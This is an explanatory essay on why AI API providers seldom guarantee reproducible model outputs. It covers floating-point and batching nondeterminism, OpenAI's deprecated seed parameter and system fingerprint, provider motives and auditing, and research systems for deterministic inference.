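# Why AI API Providers Rarely Offer Reproducible Outputs

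## What reproducible output means and why a provider might not offer it

Large language models are programs that generate text. Many companies build products on models that another company runs. They send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and pay by the amount of text sent and received. A provider is any company that sells this access. OpenAI and Anthropic are both providers and developers, because they trained the models they sell. A host is a provider that serves a model someone else trained, usually an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

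An output is reproducible if the same request, with the same settings, always returns exactly the same output. Customers of language models cannot count on this, and providers seldom promise it. Anthropic's *Glossary*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at the setting meant to remove chance, including when customers use Claude through another company's cloud. Providers also rarely promise that the whole system behind a model name will stay the same from month to month. Both gaps could be due to cost, a wish to avoid inspection, fear of lawsuits, a wish to keep changing the product, or a lack of interest among customers.

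### From a request to text

The server first cuts the request into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes and that customers pay for. A token is a word or part of one; for Claude it averages about 3.5 English characters, by Anthropic's estimate. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a higher score meaning a likelier continuation. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If $y_i$ is the score of token $i$, $N$ the number of candidates and $T$ the temperature, the probability of token $i$ is

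$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of token. If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 73% at a temperature of 1 and about 88% at 0.5, and its probability approaches 100% as the temperature falls towards zero. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most probable token instead. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to candidate tokens.

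When the temperature is above zero, the server draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. A computer calculates its random numbers from a starting number, called the seed, so the same seed gives the same series of draws. But the probabilities can still change. If the draw is 0.7310 and the first token covers the range up to 0.7311, the server picks the first token. If a rounding difference shrinks that range to 0.7309, the server picks the second token with the same draw. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two answers can differ from that point on.

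Rounding differences of this kind do occur, because a server handles many customers' requests together in a batch and, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains, the size of the batch affects the arithmetic. Most systems lack batch invariance, the property that a request's output does not depend on which other requests share its batch. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several chips and batch sizes, and found negligible variation where a probability was close to 0 or 1 and significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. A model will therefore choose the same next word again when that word's probability is close to 1, but a long answer has many places where it could change if the leading candidates often have similar probabilities.

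Customers often cannot set temperature to zero on the newest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to omit temperature and log-probabilities from any request in which the model reasons before it answers, and customers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, the company's top model when that guide appeared. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells customers to omit temperature. On two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic returns an error if a request sets temperature to anything but the default.

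Cohere, a smaller developer, is an exception. Its documentation shows an example request with a seed and states that repeating the request returns the same text. The example asks for one random word, which is about the easiest output to reproduce.

### How much hosted models varied

The best-known measurement of the problem, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024), is now old. It tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B. With the temperature set to zero and the seed fixed, each model did eight multiple-choice tasks, including college mathematics, European history and working out whether a set of directions leads back to the start. It did each task ten times with worked examples in the prompt and ten times without.

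On some tasks, accuracy was 5 to 15 percentage points higher in the best of the ten runs than in the worst. No model had repeatable accuracy on every task.

The researchers measured how often all ten runs gave the same answer to a question and how often all ten gave the same text, character for character. On the directions task with worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 99.6% of the questions and identical text for 46%. On college mathematics, it gave the same answer every time for half of the questions and identical text for none. A person reading the directions answers would hardly notice the differences in wording, but a program that expects the answer in a fixed format might fail.

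The study also reports a more alarming figure, a gap of about 70 points between best and worst possible performance. With worked examples, Mixtral got 75% of the college mathematics questions right at least once in ten runs and 3% right every time. These percentages track each question separately across the ten runs, so no customer comparing two whole runs would have seen such a large difference.

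Atil and colleagues could only speculate about what caused the variation in systems they could not inspect. But when they ran the smaller Llama model on their own machines, without the usual speed optimizations, its outputs repeated exactly, so the model alone did not cause the variation. They also found that longer outputs were less stable, which fits the token-by-token account above. In a product that runs several steps in a row, the instability compounds. If each of four steps is 95% stable, the whole chain is stable only $0.95^4$, or about 81%, of the time.

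*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* was published by a workshop in December 2025, after a first version was posted in August 2024. Its percentages are for models that are several generations behind, and the experiment cannot be repeated in the same form on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 because customers cannot set the temperature on either. The study still shows that settings meant to remove chance did not remove it on hosted systems, and that identical answers are much easier to get than identical text.

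### Four different promises

Complaints that a model "changed" run together several things that a provider could promise separately.

The strictest promise a provider can make is that replaying a request will produce exactly the same bits. A replay runs a past request again to check that it gives the recorded output. Under this promise, a single different character counts as a failure.

A provider might instead promise the same model weights (the trained parameters), usually by offering a snapshot, which is a dated and supposedly fixed version of a model. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a new version at any time. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated version of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, even though the names have the same format. Anthropic calls this mix-up a common misconception.

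Outputs also depend on the serving configuration, which is everything around the model's weights that shapes an answer. It includes the router, which is the software that selects the model or setting for each request, and any A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. It also includes quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and computation, at some risk to quality. A provider could let customers track all this with a system fingerprint, a code returned with each output that identifies the model and configuration behind it.

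The loosest promise is that average quality will stay the same, even if individual answers differ. OpenAI comes close to this on its model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, where it describes snapshots as a way to lock a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent." It gives no measure of consistency and no limit on how much results may vary. The only snapshot listed on the page is gpt-6-astra, which has no date in its name.

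A model's output can change between runs without getting worse. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times, using the same prompt. The success rate stayed close to 96% in every run. For 33 of the requirements, GPT-5 produced the same number of valid cases each time, though the cases themselves could differ. Such differences matter little to a company that only wants working tests, but they mean that an auditor trying to confirm which model wrote the tests can learn nothing from a mismatch.

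A model's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same. Anthropic states that it does not update "the weights or configuration" of an existing model name. The same page lists the router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests) and the sampling logic as parts that can change. It also tells customers that if a stable model starts to act differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. "Configuration" must therefore mean something narrower than the whole serving system, and the statement does not promise unchanged behavior.

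Fixed weights and a fixed configuration are not enough to produce bit-identical outputs, because the load on the server still varies. Identical outputs are also little evidence of quality, since a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time. Determinism can even make a measurement worse. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites an example from Miller's earlier work on true/false questions, in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the variance of the estimate from 1/12 to 1/4 and moved the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

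### The motives and what each predicts

The first explanation engineers give is cost. Batching lets one chip serve many customers, and the methods that make outputs repeatable give up some of that efficiency. If cost is the real reason, providers should sell determinism as an option once engineers have made it cheap. Providers already charge different prices for different levels of service. OpenAI charges half the standard rate for slower processing of GPT-6 Astra requests and double for fast mode, and Anthropic also charges double for fast mode on Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's price list for Astra does not include repeatable output.

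That absence is weaker evidence than it looks. Gond, Kamath and colleagues point out in *LLM-42* that a common remedy, rewriting the chip's programs to be batch-invariant, slows the server by a fixed amount however few requests need determinism. Unless a provider set machines aside for those requests, it would slow every customer on the machine for the sake of a few. The cost explanation has a second implication that is easier to test. If money is the only obstacle, providers should already be making disclosures that cost almost nothing, such as a version code with each output or a dated notice when the serving system changes.

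A provider that wanted to avoid audits, in which outsiders check that customers got what they paid for, would have reason to withhold free disclosures as well as expensive ones. OpenAI's refusal to provide log-probabilities for Astra is consistent with this motive, because outsiders can use them to compare one model with another. It is equally consistent with a security motive, because a rival can use them to train a copy of the model. OpenAI has not explained the refusal, so we can't tell which motive was behind it.

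A provider that mainly wants freedom to change its product can be expected to sell model snapshots, because business customers want them, but promise nothing about the serving system around them. Anthropic's policy matches this almost exactly. This freedom also has legitimate uses. A company that had promised never to change its safety classifiers could not fix them when someone found a way past them.

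Providers may also worry about legal liability, since an output that anyone can replay might serve as evidence against the company that sold it. A provider with that fear would be expected to disclaim consistency in its terms and guard its records of what it served. Guarded records would be stronger evidence of the fear than disclaimers, because software contracts disclaim a great deal out of habit.

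An alternative to all four explanations is that too few customers ask for reproducible output. Several researchers give reasons why customers might not ask. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a business process can be predictable even if some of its model calls aren't repeatable, provided the surrounding software controls what the variation can affect. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues against deterministic inference as a goal.

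Some customers do ask for reproducibility. A post on OpenAI's developer forum requested a dated GPT-5 snapshot so that changes to the model would not undermine published research. Its writers wanted fixed behavior, not bit-identical outputs, and accepted that OpenAI's hidden instructions to the model would stay hidden. Other researchers work around the problem. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which describes a planning system built on language models, names batching, silent model updates and changes to the provider's low-level software as sources of variation. It reports running the compared methods on the same day, using fixed model versions where the provider offered them, and repeating the work on an open-weight model to avoid depending on a provider. Researchers who can do this put little commercial pressure on providers to offer reproducible outputs.

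Weak demand is hard to distinguish from a wish to avoid audits, because in either case a provider would probably not offer reproducible output, even if it were easy to build. Clearer evidence comes when customers ask for a disclosure that would take little effort and the provider refuses, or when the provider withdraws one it used to give. Weak demand is a better explanation for a feature that never existed than for the removal of one that people were using. Even in these cases, the provider may have had a security reason, or the feature may never have worked well.

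None of these motives excludes the others. A company could have started with cost and later found the freedom convenient.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard arises when one party gains from actions that the party paying for them cannot observe. API customers face this risk because they pay for a named model but see only text. The provider could quantize the model more heavily than it admits, or serve a different or cheaper model than the one named and billed, which is called model substitution. If the model uses hidden reasoning tokens, which the provider bills for but does not show in full, the customer must also trust the provider's token count. Heavier quantization, model substitution or an inflated count could each raise the provider's profit, and the text might still look good to the customer.

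Such conduct is harder to catch when outputs already vary. If a provider promised and delivered bit-identical outputs for repeated requests, a single mismatch would show that something had changed, though not what or why. Without that promise, a different answer is normal, and the customer needs many requests and some statistics to find out whether the model is still the same.

It is tempting to go from there to an accusation, but the incentive exists for honest and dishonest providers alike. In terms of probability, evidence $E$ shifts the odds that a provider cheats by the ratio

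$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{cheating})}{P(E \mid \text{honest})}$$

If $E$ is only the fact that cheating would be profitable, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. A drop in quality is somewhat stronger evidence, but bugs can also cause one. Useful evidence would be hard to explain if the provider were honest, such as outputs that match a cheaper model and not the advertised one, or an admission by the company.

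Such observations are easier to collect about some providers than others. Outsiders can run a reference copy of an open-weight model and compare its outputs with a host's, but no customer has a reference copy of Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. A higher number of proven cases among hosts would partly reflect how much easier hosts are to check. Proof that a host served an altered model is not evidence that a large developer does the same. But if outsiders could not check a developer's model, the lack of a proven case does not show that the developer served it unaltered.

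## OpenAI's seed parameter and system fingerprint

In November 2023, OpenAI began letting API customers send a seed with a request to fix the random draws, so that they could repeat an output. It also began returning a system fingerprint with the answer, at no charge, to show when the system behind the model had changed. OpenAI has since deprecated both features, meaning that they still exist but developers should stop relying on them, and its newer API includes neither.

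### The 2023 launch

OpenAI's launch guide, *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), offered "(mostly) consistent outputs" on one version each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Customers were to pick any whole number as the seed, use it in every request and keep every other setting the same.

The fingerprint was a short code, such as fp_772e8125bb, that identified the combination of model weights, infrastructure and other configuration options used to produce the answer. OpenAI expected to change the numerical configuration "a few times a year". Two answers with the same seed, settings and fingerprint had only a small chance of differing.

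In the guide's demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a short news item about a journey to Mars. Five runs without a seed, at a temperature of 0.7, produced five different stories. Five runs with a seed of 123 and a temperature of zero still produced four different texts, as only two matched. All ten runs had the same fingerprint.

OpenAI concluded that the seed made results much more consistent. The second set of stories was more alike, with the average difference in meaning falling from 0.114 to 0.045 on a measure where zero means no difference. But OpenAI had lowered the temperature at the same time. A seed has almost no effect at a temperature of zero, so the lower temperature probably caused most of the improvement. OpenAI's guide also said that the fingerprint changes whenever a customer changes the request's settings, but in the demonstration it stayed the same when OpenAI changed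 two of them.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, published a cleaner comparison. *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* keeps the temperature at 0.7 throughout and adds only a seed. GPT-4o wrote three openings to a story about the beginning of the universe each time, with a limit of 50 tokens per opening. Without a seed, all three differed. With one, the first two were identical, and the third matched them for two sentences and one word before diverging. The seed helped, but three runs are too few to show how much.

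### What users reported

In February 2024 a developer wrote on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *No system fingerprints for GPT-4-0613*, that this older GPT-4 model returned no fingerprint. Someone replied that this was expected because only the new GPT-4 Turbo models supported reproducible outputs. Other users then had trouble getting fingerprints from two GPT-4 Turbo models, while a GPT-3.5 Turbo model still returned one. Nobody in the thread established whether this was a bug or deliberate.

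Others received different answers with the same seed. In *Seed param and reproducible output do not work*, a user asked GPT-4o mini whether a cashew apple is a berry. With the temperature at zero and the seed unchanged, the model gave "no" a probability of 82% in one call and 38% in another, so the answer flipped to "yes". The difference between the model's scores for the two answers is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the score for "no" was 1.5 higher than the score for "yes" in the first call and 0.5 lower in the second.

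That is a large swing for a rounding difference to cause. The post doesn't give the two calls' fingerprints, so they may have reached differently configured servers. The user had also picked an ambiguous question and run batches of trials until one failed, so the test shows that such a flip can happen but not how often. Another user in the thread got the same "random" number, 7.4823, from two calls with a seed, and different numbers from two calls without one.

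The forum's most thorough critic, a user called _j (2025), described the seed and the fingerprint as a false promise, arguing mainly that a seed is of little use when the model's probabilities differ from run to run. Several paragraphs of _j's explanation also appear word for word in the cashew thread, so much of the forum's case against the seed comes from one user.

### What remains of both features

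OpenAI had deprecated the seed by October 2025, when a poster in the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* asked what customers should use instead. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for the older API, now marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated, but still describes the seed as a beta feature that makes a "best effort" at determinism.

The same reference lists a replacement for most of the other settings it deprecates, such as the old limit on answer length, but lists none for the seed or the fingerprint.

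OpenAI recommends its newer Responses API for new projects. The API's reference page, *Create a model response*, lists no seed among the request settings and shows no fingerprint in the sample response. An older OpenAI guide, *Advanced usage*, still recommends both features for "(mostly) deterministic outputs" and doesn't mention that OpenAI has deprecated them. Its code examples use GPT-3.5 Turbo, so OpenAI more likely neglected to update the guide than reversed the deprecation.

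OpenAI's references do not list which models still return a fingerprint, but researchers received one from several older models in 2026. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports fingerprints collected from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 between March and May. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) records them for GPT-4.1 mini in June and August and for GPT-4.1 nano in August, but records none for one set of 2,414 trials on GPT-4.1 mini.

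The evidence for later models is thinner and suggests, by contrast, that OpenAI has dropped the fingerprint from them. In a preview copy of documentation from Cloudflare, which passes customers' requests on to OpenAI, a sample GPT-5 response has an empty fingerprint field. OpenAI's own sample response for GPT-6.2 Astra has no fingerprint field. Samples in documentation are weaker evidence than logged requests.

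### What a customer could learn from a fingerprint

If the fingerprint had worked as OpenAI described it, a customer could have compared two identical requests and drawn the following conclusions.

| Fingerprint | Output | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No sign of a change. A short or obvious answer might have repeated anyway. |
| Same | Different | Ordinary variation, which should be rare. If it is common, the code is missing something that matters. |
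| Different | Same | OpenAI changed something, but it did not affect this answer. |
| Different | Different | The change may explain the new answer, if answers rarely differ without one. |

Everything in the table depends on the fingerprint rarely changing and on answers being more stable while it stays the same. In 2026, researchers tested both conditions on OpenAI's models and found that neither held.

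In 2023 OpenAI told customers to expect the fingerprint to change a few times a year. Ristea and Mavroudis later sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names, using a single account, a fixed seed and a temperature of zero. They collected 11,600 fingerprints for each name over two months. The most stable name, a GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different fingerprints. The alias gpt-4.1 returned 223, and the most common of these came with only 7.2% of its answers.

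The fingerprints did follow a pattern, though. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot it pointed to, while the May and November 2024 snapshots shared none with any other model name. A customer could therefore have used fingerprints to work out which snapshot an alias was serving. But new fingerprints kept appearing, so customers could not treat a new one as significant in itself.

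Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested whether a matching fingerprint made a matching answer more likely. They gave models 100 requests to rank ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic problem, and repeated the set five times a day on two days. GPT-4.1 returned 19 different fingerprints in one day. In another run, which the researchers discarded because of a scheduling fault, it returned eight in 37 calls. Fingerprints that vary this quickly probably reflect many server configurations in use at once rather than a series of updates.

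When two of GPT-4.1's answers had the same fingerprint, the rankings matched 85.4% of the time. When the fingerprints differed, they matched 88.4% of the time. A customer who sees two different rankings and wonders whether the fingerprint changed can put those figures into a ratio like the one for evidence of cheating:

$$\frac{P(\text{rankings differ} \mid \text{fingerprints differ})}{P(\text{rankings differ} \mid \text{fingerprints match})} = \frac{1 - 0.884}{1 - 0.854} \approx 0.8$$

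A useful fingerprint would give a ratio well above 1. At 0.8, a changed answer does not indicate a changed configuration. The task was demanding because a single different token can alter a ranking of ten items, and Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks produced close to a worst case. Such a task should have made any benefit from matching fingerprints easier to see.

Even a large difference in behavior is hard to attribute to a new fingerprint. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, GPT-4.1 mini carried out the tested instruction in 78.7% of trials in June and in no more than half of the trials under any fingerprint in August. Both the fingerprints and the experiments had changed, and the researchers warn against using these results to compare fingerprints.

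### What other providers promise

Microsoft still labels reproducible output a preview feature, though support began with an API version from December 2023. OpenAI warned of a small chance that answers would differ even when the seed and fingerprint matched, but Microsoft calls such variation "not uncommon" and adds that longer answers are generally less deterministic.

Cohere makes the strongest promise. It tells customers that a fixed seed gives repeatable text and that a temperature of zero "will always yield the same output", with no exception for busy servers. It gives no measurements to support this. It warns that model updates may invalidate a seed, but mentions no version code that would alert customers when this happens.

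Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model ID but offers no equivalent of OpenAI's seed parameter or system fingerprint. Customers can call Claude with software written for OpenAI's API, and Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that the service silently ignores most settings it doesn't support. The Chinese edition of that document lists the system fingerprint as always empty, and an older copy lists the seed as ignored. A developer who moves a program from OpenAI to Claude and keeps the seed may therefore get neither reproducible outputs nor an error.

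Zhu and Zhang also tested Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Mistral and Qwen never returned a fingerprint. DeepSeek returned the same one throughout, and unlike OpenAI's, it was readable and listed the software build, the quantization and a date. Even with the same fingerprint, two runs of the same DeepSeek request gave the same ranking only 87.9% of the time. That was the best result of the four providers but far below the 99% that Zhu and Zhang had required of an earlier experiment.

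Customers can't rely on documentation alone to learn what a provider supports. When Zhu and Zhang checked the settings they needed, the documents were wrong four times. In one case, a server rejected requests that contained a seed, although according to the provider's documentation it would ignore the setting. Another provider refused a temperature of zero and accepted only 0.6.

In their documentation, none of these providers offers a deterministic mode for an extra charge. Cohere comes closest, but it describes an ordinary setting that any customer can use.

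### Why OpenAI might have dropped them

The technical explanation accounts well for the seed. If $q$ is the chance that a shift in the probabilities changes any one token, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens comes out identical is

$$(1-q)^n$$

Suppose $q$ is one in a thousand. An answer of 50 tokens, the length in Microsoft's example, would then repeat about 95% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about 37% of the time. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens would almost never repeat its output. This value of $q$ is only illustrative, and real tokens are not all equally likely to change, but the decline with length is consistent with Microsoft's warning about long answers. The seed would have become less useful as models began to write more, even if nobody at OpenAI intended that.

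One argument for keeping the seed parameter is that customers may have no other way to control random sampling. A user reported in *☠ GPT-5 update Documentation Errors* that GPT-5 and some earlier reasoning models reject any temperature other than 1, and at that setting every token involves a random draw. A seed would remove this source of variation. To remove the other source, OpenAI would have to make the computation itself repeatable, which costs money.

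The missing fingerprint is harder to explain in this way, because a version code doesn't need repeatable computation. The server only has to report which software and weights it is running, which the company operating it already knows. The Responses API already includes similar reporting. Its response object has 38 top-level fields, including one for the speed of service OpenAI actually used for the request. OpenAI also returned fingerprints for more than two years on models that served paying customers. Expense therefore can't be the reason that newer models lack them.

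OpenAI deprecated the fingerprint without replacing it, perhaps simply because it was poorly designed. Customers can learn little from a code that takes 223 values in two months, and such a code probably leads to many support questions. But OpenAI could have fixed this by leaving out routine details and changing the code only when the weights, the quantization or something else likely to affect answers changed. DeepSeek's code was readable and stayed constant, which suggests that this is practical, at least over the two days of the test.

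One possible reason for that choice is the freedom to change the product without explaining each change. Customers may ask about any change they can see, and a company that adjusts its servers continually may prefer not to answer. Another possible reason is security, since a code that revealed which servers had a new safety filter might help someone look for those that did not. OpenAI has given neither reason, and a coarse code like DeepSeek's would reveal much less than the old fingerprint did.

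OpenAI's withdrawal of the fingerprint is weak evidence that it wanted to avoid audits. A provider writes its own fingerprint, and Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the provider alone decides what it means. A dishonest company could serve a cheaper model and keep returning the old code. It would gain little by removing the field, and a fingerprint that never changed would look more reassuring than OpenAI's did. Avoiding audits still can't be ruled out as a motive, because the code could expose a careless company or one whose staff did not coordinate the deception.

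### How many customers wanted them

Weak demand would explain the loss of both features, but there is almost no data to test this. The launch guide says that reproducibility had "always been a big request", but this is OpenAI's own account, given while it was presenting the feature. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft states in its documentation what share of requests used a seed, or how many customers stored the fingerprints they received.

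The forum threads show that some developers tried both features and complained, but not how many others were satisfied or never noticed. The users who wrote disagreed with each other. In *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, a developer struggled to reproduce results and received no fingerprint. The reply was, "There is little need for actual reproducible results in practice." A user in the cashew thread thought it was valuable to know when a model had been updated, even if its answers weren't repeatable.

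Researchers have the clearest need for reproducible outputs. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) lists fixed seeds, system fingerprints and archived outputs among the measures that support reproducibility, but warns that OpenAI's fingerprint changes often. This is evidence that the feature was useful, though academics probably account for a small part of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI can count the requests that included a seed before it deprecated the setting, and a very low number would be the easiest defense of its decision.

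## What deterministic serving costs

OpenAI's seed parameter fixed the random draws but not the arithmetic behind the probabilities. Making that arithmetic repeatable slows a server down, and in January 2026 researchers found that it could cut throughput by more than half. By November the best published method had reduced the loss to between 4% and 16%. A provider that promises identical outputs also has to keep its chips, software and settings fixed, and engineers have made much less progress on making that easier.

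### Why the same request gives different numbers

Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. The exact total is 1,012.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 plus 4 makes 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. The same happens with the other two 4s, so the total is 1,000. If it adds in pairs, the first pair again rounds to 1,000, but the second pair makes 8. Adding 8 to 1,000 makes 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

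$$((1000+4)+4)+4 \rightarrow 1000 \qquad\qquad (1000+4)+(4+4) \rightarrow 1010$$

The graphics chips (GPUs) that run language models switch between these two orders. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. A GPU has many cores that work at the same time. When the server is handling one request, there is only one row to add, so the software splits it between two cores and then adds the two results. When the server is handling four requests, there are enough rows to keep both cores busy, and each core adds whole rows from left to right. Each method is the faster one for its number of requests. The numbers behind a customer's answer therefore depend on how many requests from other customers the server is handling at the same time.

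A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same outputs, but no customer controls the whole set. Thinking Machines Lab showed that a common explanation for varying outputs is mostly wrong for language models. According to that explanation, the cores finish at unpredictable times and the chip adds their results in whatever order they arrive. But repeating one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gave identical bits every time.

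*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with unmodified serving software. The number of other requests in the batch could change an output, but their content never did. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the number of other requests also made no difference while the model processed the prompt.

Cankaya found one exception, a program for some quantized models that adds results in order of arrival. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found another in *BlockLock*. The default software for one step of the model gave varying results on an Nvidia H100 even when a request ran alone. In one run a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of the two leading tokens, and the text diverged from there.

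### A thousand identical requests

In September 2025 Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect and removed it. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open-weight Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". Both are correct, and a rounding difference was enough to change which one the model produced.

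They then replaced the model's kernels (the small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip) with batch-invariant versions, and all 1,000 answers matched.

A batch-invariant kernel splits a sum the same way whatever the batch size. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 when the server is quiet and into fewer, larger pieces when it is busy. The batch-invariant kernel always splits them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. This keeps the order of addition the same, but the chip runs less efficiently because the split doesn't adjust to the load.

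Horace He and colleagues tested speed on a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on one GPU. Generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after they improved one kernel. The improved version produced about 38% fewer tokens per second than the ordinary kernels. They had not tried hard to make it fast, and they presented the result as evidence that deterministic serving was usable.

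### Checking only the requests that need it

Two popular open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, soon added deterministic modes based on this work. Gond and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, measured how SGLang's mode affected throughput on a shared server. The server produced 845 tokens per second with ten ordinary requests and 931 with eleven. When the eleventh request required deterministic output, all eleven had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second.

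That was a small batch. In larger tests, each with 4,096 requests, the deterministic mode reduced throughput by between 24% and 36%.

LLM-42 lets the server generate tokens as usual and checks them afterwards. After generating a few dozen tokens for a request, the server runs them through the model again in a batch of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the tokens match, the server sends them to the customer. At the first mismatch, it keeps the tokens before that point, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, discards the rest and continues from there.

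Checking is faster than generating because the server already has the tokens and can process them all at once. Checks seldom find a difference, and in one test more than half of the requests passed every check. Checking longer stretches is more efficient but wastes more work when a token differs. The server had to regenerate about 7% of its output when it checked every 32 tokens, and about 46% when it checked every 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together.

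With LLM-42, the server in the eleven-request example produced 911 tokens per second, within 3% of its normal speed. Customers turn determinism on with a setting in the request, and requests without it skip the checks, so a provider could sell determinism as an option.

Zhao and colleagues later got less favorable results for LLM-42. It threw away 18% of tokens on a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters and 45% on a mixture-of-experts model. Many large models use the mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. They think the share was probably higher because a rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network, which changes the result much more than rounding alone. When every request needed determinism, Zhao and colleagues found LLM-42 slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, whereas Gond and colleagues had found it faster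 than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one workload.

### Keeping the batch the same size

Zhao and colleagues, some of whom work on Tencent's Hunyuan models, took a different approach with their system, CoRun. Most fast kernels treat every request in a batch alike and change their order of addition only when the batch size changes, so CoRun keeps batch sizes fixed. It processes each prompt separately, then generates tokens in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy entries.

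In one test, generating the next token for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. Over whole workloads, vLLM's batch-invariant mode reduced throughput by up to 74%, and CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that mode's.

CoRun works best when the server is full, for example when a developer is testing a model on thousands of questions. It is a poor fit for a public API, where traffic rises and falls. When only one request was active, filling the batch to more than 64 places made CoRun slower than the batch-invariant mode. Prompts also have to wait for each other. In one run that started with 256 requests, the server spent the first 30 seconds processing prompts and generated no output.

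Qi and colleagues built their own version of CoRun and found that requests took more than three times as long as with ordinary batching. Their alternative, BlockLock, lets the server read prompts together but gives each one a row of fixed width, so a longer prompt beside it cannot change the arithmetic. With BlockLock, requests took less than 1% longer than with the standard batching in PyTorch, a general machine-learning library. That baseline is easier to match than a full serving program, and the provider still has to fix the batch size in advance.

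### Whether the existing modes work

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang are in fact deterministic. They compared the model's raw scores bit for bit while changing the batch, how the server divided a long prompt, whether it read or generated a token, and whether it reused saved work from an earlier request.

With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, the modes of both programs had mismatches in all four categories. One cause was a kernel whose behavior depended on the length of other requests in the batch. Qin and colleagues do not call these bugs, since the modes may still do what their makers intended. But a host that switched on one of these modes and promised customers identical outputs could break the promise without knowing it.

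Qin and colleagues' system, Vosti, chooses its kernels before the server starts and never changes them. It reuses saved work only if all the earlier tokens match exactly. They wrote a computer-checkable proof that these rules make the outputs repeatable, but the proof assumes that some components, such as the kernel compiler, work correctly. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes. It was slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang, and slower than SGLang's deterministic modes in a test of long conversations. It runs on only one GPU, while providers split their largest models across several.

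### Detent and near-normal speed

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed in *DETENT* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Outputs vary because the serving software uses the batch to choose a kernel and its settings. Existing deterministic modes prevent this by allowing only one conservative choice for each operation. Detent instead analyzes the code that makes the choice, finds the smallest set of values through which the batch can influence it, and fixes those values.

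Detent had to hold six values constant while the server runs for Llama 3.1 70B, and nine for a Qwen mixture-of-experts model. Before the server goes into use, Detent tries different values on sample traffic and keeps the fastest.

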